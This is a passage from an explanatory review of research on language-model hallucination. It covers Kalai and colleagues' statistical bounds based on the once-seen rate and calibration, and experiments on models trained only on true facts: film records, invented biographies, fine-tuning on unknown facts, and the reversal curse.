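The value of k makes no difference, because a model fails the test equally often whether it accepts every date, no date or half of them. Since that failure rate is one half, 2 × err_iiv is at least about the missing mass, and we can use Turing's estimate to replace the missing mass with the once-seen rate.

The term (35 + 6 ln N)/√N allows for the chance that Turing's estimate is off or that the random dates happen to suit the classifier. It shrinks as the data grow because a person whom the source mentions often is very unlikely to be missing from a large sample. No single missing person therefore has much weight, and good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

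Suppose 20% of birthday statements are once-seen facts. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the 2/|E| term is 0.55 percentage points. With 100 million training examples, the allowance for luck is 1.46 points, and the minimum error rate is 18.0% minus δ. With one million examples, the allowance is 11.8 points, and the minimum drops to 7.7% minus δ.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Error rate that some calibrated model will not exceed |
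|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None (the formula is below zero) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The examples here are statements about birthdays, including statements that someone's birthday is unknown. A corpus of ten trillion tokens could easily contain fewer than 100 million of them. For smaller collections the proof gives only a weak minimum error rate, which doesn't mean the model does better. The 2024 theorem subtracts only 0.7 percentage points for chance at a million examples, so it gives the tighter minimum of the two for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives.

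The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which shows that the minimum can't be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that remembers every birthday in its data. For anyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the source would, and otherwise picks a date at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with at least 99% probability its error rate is at most

once-seen rate − once-seen rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

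where |E| here is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. At one million examples, its error rate is between about 19% and 21%, far above the guaranteed minimum of 7.7%.

Since this model recalls every fact it has seen, all its errors are fabrications. The theorem therefore shows that some fabrication remains even with error-free data, but not that any misrecall does. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about invented references to books and articles, which were among the most notorious hallucinations when they wrote. Most real references appear several times, so the once-seen rate should be low and statistics alone cannot explain these errors. They suggest that a model may be too small to store everything it has read.

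### What happens if the data include "I don't know"

The theorem allows for abstentions in the training data, and they lower the minimum because the once-seen rate counts only facts stated in the data but divides by all the examples. If we add ten entries to the obituary collection that list the person's birthday as unknown, the rate falls from 4/10 to 4/20.

Abstentions in the training data are of limited help, because a calibrated model copies how often writers abstain, not why they do. Suppose that writers who discuss obscure people say "I don't know" 10% of the time and give the right birthday 90% of the time. When asked about an obscure person whose birthday wasn't in its training data, the model also abstains 10% of the time, and the other 90% of the time it gives a date that is almost always wrong. The writers abstained when they didn't know the birthday, but the model is missing different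 birthdays than they were. To avoid these errors, it would have to abstain whenever its own training data lacked the answer, and no writer could have known when that would be.

### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem for arbitrary facts depends on several premises, and they do not all matter equally:

- The training data contain no errors, which if anything favours the model.
- The data are finite, and the source would go on to state facts that they lack. If the data already contained every fact the source could state, the missing mass would be zero.
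- The model is calibrated, so that δ is small. Each point of miscalibration takes a point off the minimum.
- The facts have no pattern. If birthdays followed from names, a model could work out dates it had never read.
- Each fact has a single wording, such as a date in a fixed format. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are many ways to say the same thing.
- The training examples are independent draws from one source, and people later ask questions in the same proportions.

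Real corpora violate the last premise, which can make the once-seen rate understate or overstate errors. If two newspapers print the same obituary, the person no longer counts as once-seen, even though the second copy contains nothing new. With enough reprints, the once-seen rate could be close to zero while the corpus still omitted most people. Removing duplicates partly corrects this. Users may also ask mainly about famous people, whose birthdays the corpus repeats many times. A chatbot could then make far fewer errors than its once-seen rate suggests.

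Of the two models that Kalai and colleagues exempt, the perfect predictor would take a prohibitive amount of data to learn, and the one that always says "I don't know" is badly calibrated because questions in real text are usually followed by answers.

A more useful model lies between these two. It would remember every birthday in its data and say "I don't know" for everyone else. If the once-seen rate is 20% and the source always gives an answer, this model's δ is also about 20%, because it abstains about 20% of the time and the source never does. The once-seen rate and δ cancel in the formula, so the minimum error rate is zero. Calibration and truthfulness conflict on exactly the facts that the corpus omits. Because a model can abstain on those facts, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are not inevitable, despite the title of the 2024 paper. Post-training could in principle turn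 a calibrated base model into something like this one, but whether it does in practice is a separate question.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove, within the 2024 framework, that an innovative model hallucinates with high probability whether or not it is calibrated. One version of the original bound weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Their bound does not weaken in this way, so more data alone would not stop an innovative model from hallucinating.

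Their result depends heavily on the framework's assumption that true statements are rare and that nothing in the data helps to tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Given that assumption, it is not surprising that a model is usually wrong when it says something new. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if the source could have produced it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain is a hallucination.

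The assumption that almost all unseen statements are false seems right for birthdays but wrong for much of science. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead divides statements into three groups: those in the data, a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling, and a vast remainder that is almost all false. If each frontier statement has a chance between α and β of being true, the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). At α = β = ½, a model makes one discovery there for each falsehood. If such a model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements, all of them on the frontier, about 10% of what it says would be false, instead of almost 20%.

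The once-seen rate sets the limit on discoveries too, because both new truths and new falsehoods come from outside the corpus. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on datasets with different once-seen rates. Some models proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and others proposed changes to DNA sequences to produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A discovery counted only if it exactly matched a result published after the model's training data ended. Models trained with more once-seen facts made more discoveries in both fields, though the link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. These experiments counted true guesses, so they don't show whether the minimum on false ones holds. To test that, researchers have trained models on small artificial worlds in which they control every statement.

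## Experiments that trained models only on true statements

Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts that models will hallucinate more as the share of training statements that appear only once rises, even when the data contain no errors. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, describe their work as the first experimental test of this prediction. They trained models on datasets of true statements, varied the share that appeared only once, and counted the falsehoods the models produced.

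The researchers did not check whether their results satisfied the exact formula. The strength of each effect varied a lot with the type of model, its size and the data, so they treat the formula as a qualitative guide. According to the formula, hallucination should go up with the once-seen rate and can come down when calibration gets worse, because the formula subtracts miscalibration.

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026 and lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers. They know the theory well enough to catch mistakes but have an interest in its success, so a replication by other researchers would be especially useful.

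### Film records

Miao and Kearns took true facts about films from IMDb, an online film database. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They made a random number of copies of each fact and drew 10,000 training examples from the pool.

The number of copies of each fact came from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few very large ones. A fact gets more than x copies with probability x^−γ, where the researchers choose γ. At γ = 1, one fact in 100 gets more than 100 copies, and at γ = 2 only one in 10,000 does. With a low γ, a few facts fill most of the training data and the once-seen rate is low. The rate rises as γ increases.

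The experiment used these examples to train bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. If half of the examples that mention a director are comedies, the model writes "comedy" after that director's name half the time. Each model then generated 10,000 film facts. As the once-seen rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, in nearly a straight line.

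This supports the direction of the prediction but provides little evidence about the size of the minimum hallucination rate, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the once-seen rate and the two rose together. At a once-seen rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% satisfies the formula as long as miscalibration is at least about 50 points.

The bigram models also misrecall facts that the data state correctly, whereas the theorem guarantees only fabrications. Suppose the data include a 1994 drama and a 2001 comedy by the same director. The model may list the drama's cast, title and director and then continue with "comedy" and 2001, because its choice of genre depends only on the director. A dataset with more once-seen facts also contains more different facts to mix up, so part of the rise from 0% to 50% could come from the model's short context. Miao and Kearns found that models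 that look further back hallucinate less, but the relationship between the three quantities stayed the same.

### Biographies of invented people

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four existing transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots. Two were versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2. All four are small by current standards, with about 60 million to 770 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

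The researchers invented 10,000 people and gave each one a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They wrote the biographies from four sets of sentence templates. They again used Pareto distributions to control repetition, which produced once-seen rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The data contain no errors because the researchers made up the facts.

The experiments used two measures of error. The hallucination rate is the share of false statements in biographies the model writes without a prompt. Inaccuracy is how often the model gives the wrong answer when completing a sentence about a particular person, such as one that gives their name and ends "birthday is". With a lower once-seen rate, the models learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled more details correctly.

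### Repeating examples to reduce hallucination

If the minimum hallucination rate is the once-seen rate minus miscalibration, a developer can lower it by making the model less calibrated. Miao and Kearns did this by repeating a randomly chosen part of the training data. In one set of bigram experiments, giving 312 of 5,000 film facts an extra count halved hallucination in some cases. Repeating all 5,000 made no difference, because every fact kept the same share of the data.

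The main result comes from T5-Small, the smallest of the four transformers, trained on biographies with a once-seen rate of 27.65%. The first two-thirds of training proceeded as usual. After that, 5% of the biographies counted ten times each, and hallucination fell by about 40%.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. For every 100 biographies, the model now trains on 95 ordinary ones and ten copies of each of the other five, so the repeated 5% make up 34% of its training. It learns to write about those people far more often than they appear in the source, which leaves less probability for everything else, including people absent from its training data. If we treat the repeated data as an ordinary dataset, its once-seen rate falls from 27.65% to about 18%, a drop of about a third, which is not far from the measured 40%.

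The source would still mention the people missing from the data as often as before, but the model writes about them less often, and this mismatch is the miscalibration. The result fits Das and Srivastava's finding that, within this framework, a model's hallucination rate is proportional to the probability it gives to statements outside its data.

However, the formula gives only a minimum. Worse calibration lowers the minimum without forcing the model down to it, and miscalibration that moves probability towards unseen statements would increase hallucination. The timing of the repetition changed the result, and the best timing depended on the model:

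| Model | Approximate parameters | Hallucination after early repetition | Hallucination after late repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | Little or no change | Fell by up to 40% |
| T5-Large | 770 million | Little or no change | Fell |
| GPT-2 Medium | 350 million | Fell by 8–10% | Rose |
| GPT-2 Large | 770 million | Fell by 8–10% | Rose |

Repeating examples both early and late helped none of them. Miao and Kearns suspect that the difference comes from the models' designs. T5 uses one network to read its input and another to write, while GPT-2 does both with a single network, as most current chatbots do. The 40% reduction was in T5, and GPT-2, whose design is closer to a chatbot's, improved much less.

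According to the paper's introduction, repetition significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations (p < 0.01). But the significance test described later in the paper compares the models' calibration before and after repetition, not their hallucination rates. That test found a significant change in every configuration except those with a duplication factor of 1. This is good evidence that repetition disturbs calibration, but it doesn't show how many of the reductions in hallucination were statistically significant.

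Repetition also has drawbacks, including extra computation. The settings that Miao and Kearns recommend reduced hallucination by up to 38% with 1.5 times the usual computation, and some others reduced it by up to 62% with 2.5 times. A model may also bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. Miao and Kearns compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also warn that heavy repetition could make a model worse at tasks that depend on rules, such as arithmetic. It could make a model less useful for research too, because the minimum rate of new discoveries that Uzunoglu and colleagues derive also falls as calibration gets worse.

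A more basic problem is that the hallucination rate measures only what the model writes unprompted. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for details about particular people, repetition left its error rate roughly unchanged, while ordinary training kept reducing it. So the model produced fewer unprompted falsehoods largely by writing about different people. Chatbot users choose the subject, and those who ask about people outside the repeated 5% would gain little.

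Developers can't calculate miscalibration for a real corpus because it depends on the true distribution of text. Miao and Kearns therefore replace it with √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. At D = 0.02, the formula subtracts 10 percentage points from the once-seen rate. In the film experiments, D followed true miscalibration closely. But the researchers measure D on the training examples, so a model that only reproduced them would have a D of zero, and the formula would wrongly predict hallucination at roughly the once-seen rate.

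### Learning facts from nothing

The four transformers that Miao and Kearns fine-tuned had already been pretrained on a large amount of uncorrected web text. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained models from scratch only on biographies of invented people, which is much closer to pretraining on an error-free corpus.

Their standard experiment uses 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each attribute has 25 sentence templates. The model trains on 20 of them and is tested on the other five, so it has to learn the facts rather than memorize whole sentences. It has 44 million parameters and trains on about two million biographies, or 32 for each person.

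Learning happened in three phases. The model first learned which answers were possible, for example that one of 200 universities follows a phrase like "received their education in". A model at this stage gives each university a probability of 1/200, so its cross-entropy is ln 200, or about 5.3. Performance then stayed at this level for a long plateau. The model started to connect particular people with their attributes only after the plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

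During the plateau, the model was learning which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. Transformers do this through a mechanism called attention. To predict a birthplace, the model has to use the person's name, but early in training it attended more to the words that show which attribute comes next. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

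Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people it had not been trained on. It began making confident errors about them as soon as it started to learn facts about the people in the training data. Its cross-entropy on the unseen people rose above the no-knowledge level, because it favoured particular wrong answers where a calibrated model would have guessed evenly. For example, if a model gives 90% of its probability to one wrong university and spreads the rest evenly, the right one gets about 0.05%, and the cross-entropy rises from 5.3 to 7.6. The model was still less confident about the unseen people than about the ones it had read about, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers were guesses.

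These fabrications happened even though each person appeared about 32 times in the data, which made the once-seen rate practically zero. The theorem sets no minimum fabrication rate here because the source would never have mentioned the 16,000 strangers. If users often ask about people missing from a corpus, the once-seen rate could greatly underestimate how often a model will fabricate.

Real text mentions some people far more than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person appear with a frequency proportional to i^−α. At α = 0.7, the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, probably because the model can learn from a few frequent people how to look up a name, then apply this to everyone else.

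Models take longer to learn facts about people who appear rarely in the training data. In one experiment with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the others. The model learned the celebrities' details but was only about 50% accurate on everyone else, after reading roughly 11 true biographies of each. The data had stated every answer correctly, so these errors were failures of recall.

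A schedule that changed during training worked better. The model first trained on a small group of people, which shortened the plateau, and then on all 128,000 equally often, reaching 94.92% accuracy. Skewed data therefore helped a model learn to recall facts, but equal coverage was better for learning the facts themselves. Miao and Kearns's finding that models hallucinate less when fewer facts appear only once in training doesn't mean that a developer should make a corpus as repetitive as possible.

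### How much carries over to a real corpus

The experiments on invented people show that a model can fabricate after training only on true statements, so accurate training data do not guarantee truthful output. The experiments are much less informative about how many falsehoods a commercial model would produce after similar training.

Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases in models with 163 million and 400 million parameters, and the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. A far larger model should be able to store more facts and so make fewer misrecalls, but extra storage can't supply the birthday of someone its training data never mentions. Small models are therefore a better guide to fabrication than to misrecall.

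The artificial text also differs from real text in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. The researchers choose each person's birthplace, university and employer independently, so knowing one doesn't help a model guess the others. In real life, someone born in Shanghai is more likely to have studied there, and a model could use such patterns to guess better than chance. But ordinary text could be harder to learn from, because it often states facts indirectly or spreads them across several sentences, while the templates always put the name before the answer.

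Almost all the facts in these datasets are arbitrary, so the experiments can't show what share of a chatbot's errors concern arbitrary facts. They also don't compare a clean dataset with a copy that contains errors, which would show how much cleaning helps. A commercial-scale version would need trillions of verified words, and neither group attempted this. The largest model that Zucchet and colleagues trained was trained only on text about six attributes of invented people.

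### How new facts disturb old ones

Experiments that fine-tune larger models on real facts avoid some of these limitations and show that training on true statements can cause errors. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues gave the first careful demonstration in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Researchers including John Schulman had already suspected that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned could teach it to make things up.

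To find out which facts PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked it questions about real people, places and works. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 17 answers per set, and classified a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets of true facts, varying the share that was unknown, and tested it on other questions.

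The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to the test questions. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half of the dataset is unknown, learning all of the unknown half would lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the actual experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end of training.

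The damage was much worse when all the fine-tuning facts were unknown to the model. On test questions that the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Learning where unfamiliar places are located also made the model worse at questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm, and replacing their answers with "I don't know" also helped. With half of the examples relabelled, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% and did not fall with further training, though by the end it answered only 55.6% of all questions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied similar lessons to its Llama 3 models by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the models had learned in pretraining. The study's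 main weakness is that it used only one model, because checking which facts a model had learned took more than 15 million answers.

Zucchet and colleagues saw similar damage in their small models. When they fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new data only partly prevented this loss.

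There are several possible causes. The model may develop a general habit of answering questions whether or not it has learned the answers, as Schulman suggested. It may run out of room to store facts. Or learning a new fact may interfere with similar facts that the model already stores. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments designed to separate these explanations.

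The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. In the basic experiment, the smaller Qwen model was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy stayed stable without the unknown facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

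The researchers then taught the model invented locations and a country for each. Some locations had city-like names made from parts of real names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. After it had learned a million new facts, the city-like names had reduced its accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 points, while the codes had reduced it by at most 4. If a general habit of guessing or a lack of storage had caused the drop, it should have been similar in both cases.

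With 10,000 new facts, the researchers also tested names that were partly code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction:

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
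| City-like names with two parts replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names with one part replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. It gives every possible answer to a question a score and picks the highest. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, but it also changes the scores for other places:

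change in Milan's score for Greece = learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

A single new fact has little effect, but the changes from many facts accumulate, and the model gets Milan wrong once its score for Greece exceeds its score for Italy. In this account, the risk of forgetting a fact depends on the model's initial confidence in it and on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. This explains why a million random codes did so little harm. Kaplan and colleagues stress that the account is qualitative, so it predicts which names will cause more damage but not exactly how much. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work consistent with this account, in which learning new facts made models more likely to give those facts' answers even in unrelated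 contexts.

The researchers reduced the loss of known facts with *self-distillation*, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on known facts, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the facts, adding a penalty whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's. With this penalty, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters worked much worse, probably because many parameter changes are harmless, while changes in predictions cause errors.

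When a developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, a simpler option is to update only the attention parts of the network and leave the rest fixed. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model still learned to answer questions in the right format and its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%, but it learned only 1% of the unknown ones.

They also tested both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset in which facts come up only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation, and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on a test of instruction following, and attention-only training did somewhat worse.

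Correcting a model by fine-tuning it on true facts that its corpus left out may therefore make it get other facts wrong that it used to get right, especially ones about similar names. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes still store those facts, and that fine-tuning has only damaged its ability to recall them.

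## Wrong answers about facts the data state correctly

A model can learn a true sentence word for word and still answer a question about it wrongly, even if no later training disturbed what it learned. Kalai and colleagues' theorem for arbitrary facts does not predict these errors. A neural network learns to continue text rather than storing facts in a list it can look up. Whether it can then answer a question depends on how the text worded the fact, which part came first, what the model's design can represent, and what else the corpus connects with the same words. Changing the training data can reduce some of these errors, but the useful changes add variety or coverage to text that was already true.

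### Facts that a model memorizes but cannot retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. Zucchet and colleagues later adapted this dataset.

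Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had trained on those people's biographies but had never seen a question about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

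In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the six sentences always in the same order. The model went through the data 540 times and could predict the start of each detail with over 99% accuracy, yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models, more passes and different fine-tuning settings did not fix this. The model did best on birth dates (33% correct), the only detail that always came straight after the person's name.

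Varying the biographies made an enormous difference:

| Training text about each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, random order | 96.6% |

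To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model and trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When each person had one biography, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time, hardly better than chance, until just before the employer's name. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before it, as if being born on 2 October 1996 and attending MIT implied working for Meta. A question gives only the person's name, so most of those cues are missing.

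When each person had five reworded and reordered biographies, the classifier could predict all six details almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them. The surrounding words changed between versions, so the person's name was the only reliable cue, and the model learned to connect each detail to it. The results of a second classifier, which used only the name, closely tracked the model's accuracy on the questions.

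Real pretraining data are more varied than the data in the basic experiment, because the web describes well-known people in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether this variety also helps a model answer questions about obscure people. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more realistic version, with biographies written by Meta's Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help. A commercial model has probably learned from enough varied biographies to retrieve many details that it has read in only one wording, but this may be less true of subjects where nearly all the text follows a single format.

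Better data therefore help a lot here if the developer adds them early enough. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text before pretraining. Even a small model can do this, because it doesn't need to know whether the facts are true, as Grok would under Musk's plan to have it find and correct errors. Allen-Zhu and Li also suggest including questions and answers in pretraining. When they did this for half of the people in their data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

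Rewriting an accurate corpus with a language model can also introduce errors. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave Llama a few details about an invented woman called Nicole Kevin Pratt and asked for a short biography, it added a husband, three children and a vice-presidency at Procter & Gamble. These additions did no harm in an experiment about invented people, but a developer who rewrote real biographies this way would add fabrications to the training data.

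### Facts that a model learns in only one direction

Allen-Zhu and Li's questions gave a person's name and asked for a detail, following the order of the biographies. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested questions that gave the detail and asked for the name. A model that has learned "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may fail to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?"

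They had GPT-4 write fictitious facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Some facts always put the name first, and others always put the description first. There were 30 facts of each type, with 30 paraphrases of each fact that kept the same order. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 gave the right answer to questions with new wording:

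| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave the model the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same dataset. The result was the same for four sizes of GPT-3, and a version of Llama also failed. Adding other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that facts are reversible, did not help, and neither did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 examples to 40,000. Rewording therefore cannot solve this problem if every version puts the same thing first.

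A model such as GPT-4 can work out that B is A if the prompt contains "A is B". Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure to learn this from training data comes from how training changes the model. Learning to predict "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" after "Daphne Barrington" changes what the model associates with her name. That step doesn't require the model to predict her name from the film, so its associations with the film need not change.

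These were fine-tuning experiments, but Berglund and colleagues report that a companion paper to the biography study found the same complete failure in models trained from scratch. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the child from the parent's name, it succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

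This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training data. Some of the failures may also have been refusals, since OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how often the model named the wrong child. Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

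Later work has mostly confirmed that the order of the training text is the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) showed in controlled experiments that models could fail at reversal even when they understood inverse relations such as husband and wife. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

The training method also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks and so sometimes predicts earlier words from later ones. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

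A very large corpus may still state some facts in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few things to appear very often and most things to appear rarely. Suppose that one in ten mentions of a family relationship puts the parent first. A family with 1,000 mentions will have about 100 in that order, but a family with ten mentions has a 35% chance of having none. A larger corpus adds more rarely mentioned families as well as more frequently mentioned ones.

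Their remedy uses every training text twice, once normally and once with its words in reverse order, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. For the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinarily trained models. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, instead changed the fine-tuning data, which raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversal tasks from nearly 0% to 50%. They also proved that even a very simple transformer can learn to reverse facts with this method, which challenges the idea that next-word prediction makes the failure unavoidable.

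None of this shows that models come to treat the two directions as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two training methods that improve reversal and found that both work only if training makes the model predict whatever originally came first. The models seemed to store the two directions separately. If so, a developer who wants both directions has to train the model on both.

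A program could add reversed sentences to a corpus, but it would have to account for what each sentence means. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a reversal through the inverse relation, so the reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice". Simply swapping the two ends of a sentence can turn a true statement into a false one, as when "every whale is a mammal" becomes "every mammal is a whale", and so could add errors to a corpus that had none.

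### Models that are badly suited to a task

Some models would make mistakes however many true sentences they read, because their design cannot represent the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, the type that chooses each word from the two before it. The model has to finish two sentences, each about someone who "lost it and was completely out of…". One sentence begins with "She" and the other with "He", so the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". At the point where the model has to choose, it has access only to "out of", which is the same in both sentences. Suppose that it gives "her mind" a probability of a and "his mind" a probability of 1 − a. If the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is

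½(1 − a) + ½a = ½

whatever the value of a. The corpus could contain each sentence a million times and the model would still be wrong half the time.

The main inequality from Kalai and colleagues' proof sets no minimum when there is only one wrong answer, but Theorem 4 of the *Nature* paper does. It applies when every prompt has exactly one valid answer and "I don't know" isn't an option:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

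C is the smallest number of possible answers to any prompt. G is the set of all Is-It-Valid classifiers that can be made from a given type of model by choosing its parameters and a probability threshold, and opt(G) is the lowest error rate among them. Every classifier made from a trigram model must give "her mind" the same label after both prompts, although it is valid after one and an error after the other. The best classifier is therefore wrong half the time, and with C = 2 the formula gives a minimum error rate for the model of 2 × ½ × ½, or one half. If there were four possible answers and the best classifier did no better than chance, the minimum would be 75%, the same as the error rate of random guessing.

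Theorem 4, unlike the other theorems, has no calibration term, so making the model less calibrated would not lower the minimum, but using a better type of model would. To get the example right, a model has to use the first word of the sentence, eight words before the choice. A table of every possible run of eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10³² entries, so extending a trigram model that far would take an impossible amount of data. Transformers can use words much further back without such a table, and they rarely make this mistake. Calculating opt(G) for transformers is very hard, so the theorem explains a kind of error but does not predict how often a modern chatbot will make it.

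Kalai and colleagues' other example is counting letters. Models usually receive text as tokens, so "DEEPSEEK" may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in that word, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out first. They assume the two models had similar training data, in which case the difference must lie in the models. They also mention that such questions may be rare in the training data. More examples of spelling could help with that, but the corpus contains no error to correct.

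Language models may invent references to books and articles for a similar reason, since real references usually appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles, because a database of titles built from the same data would be more reliable.

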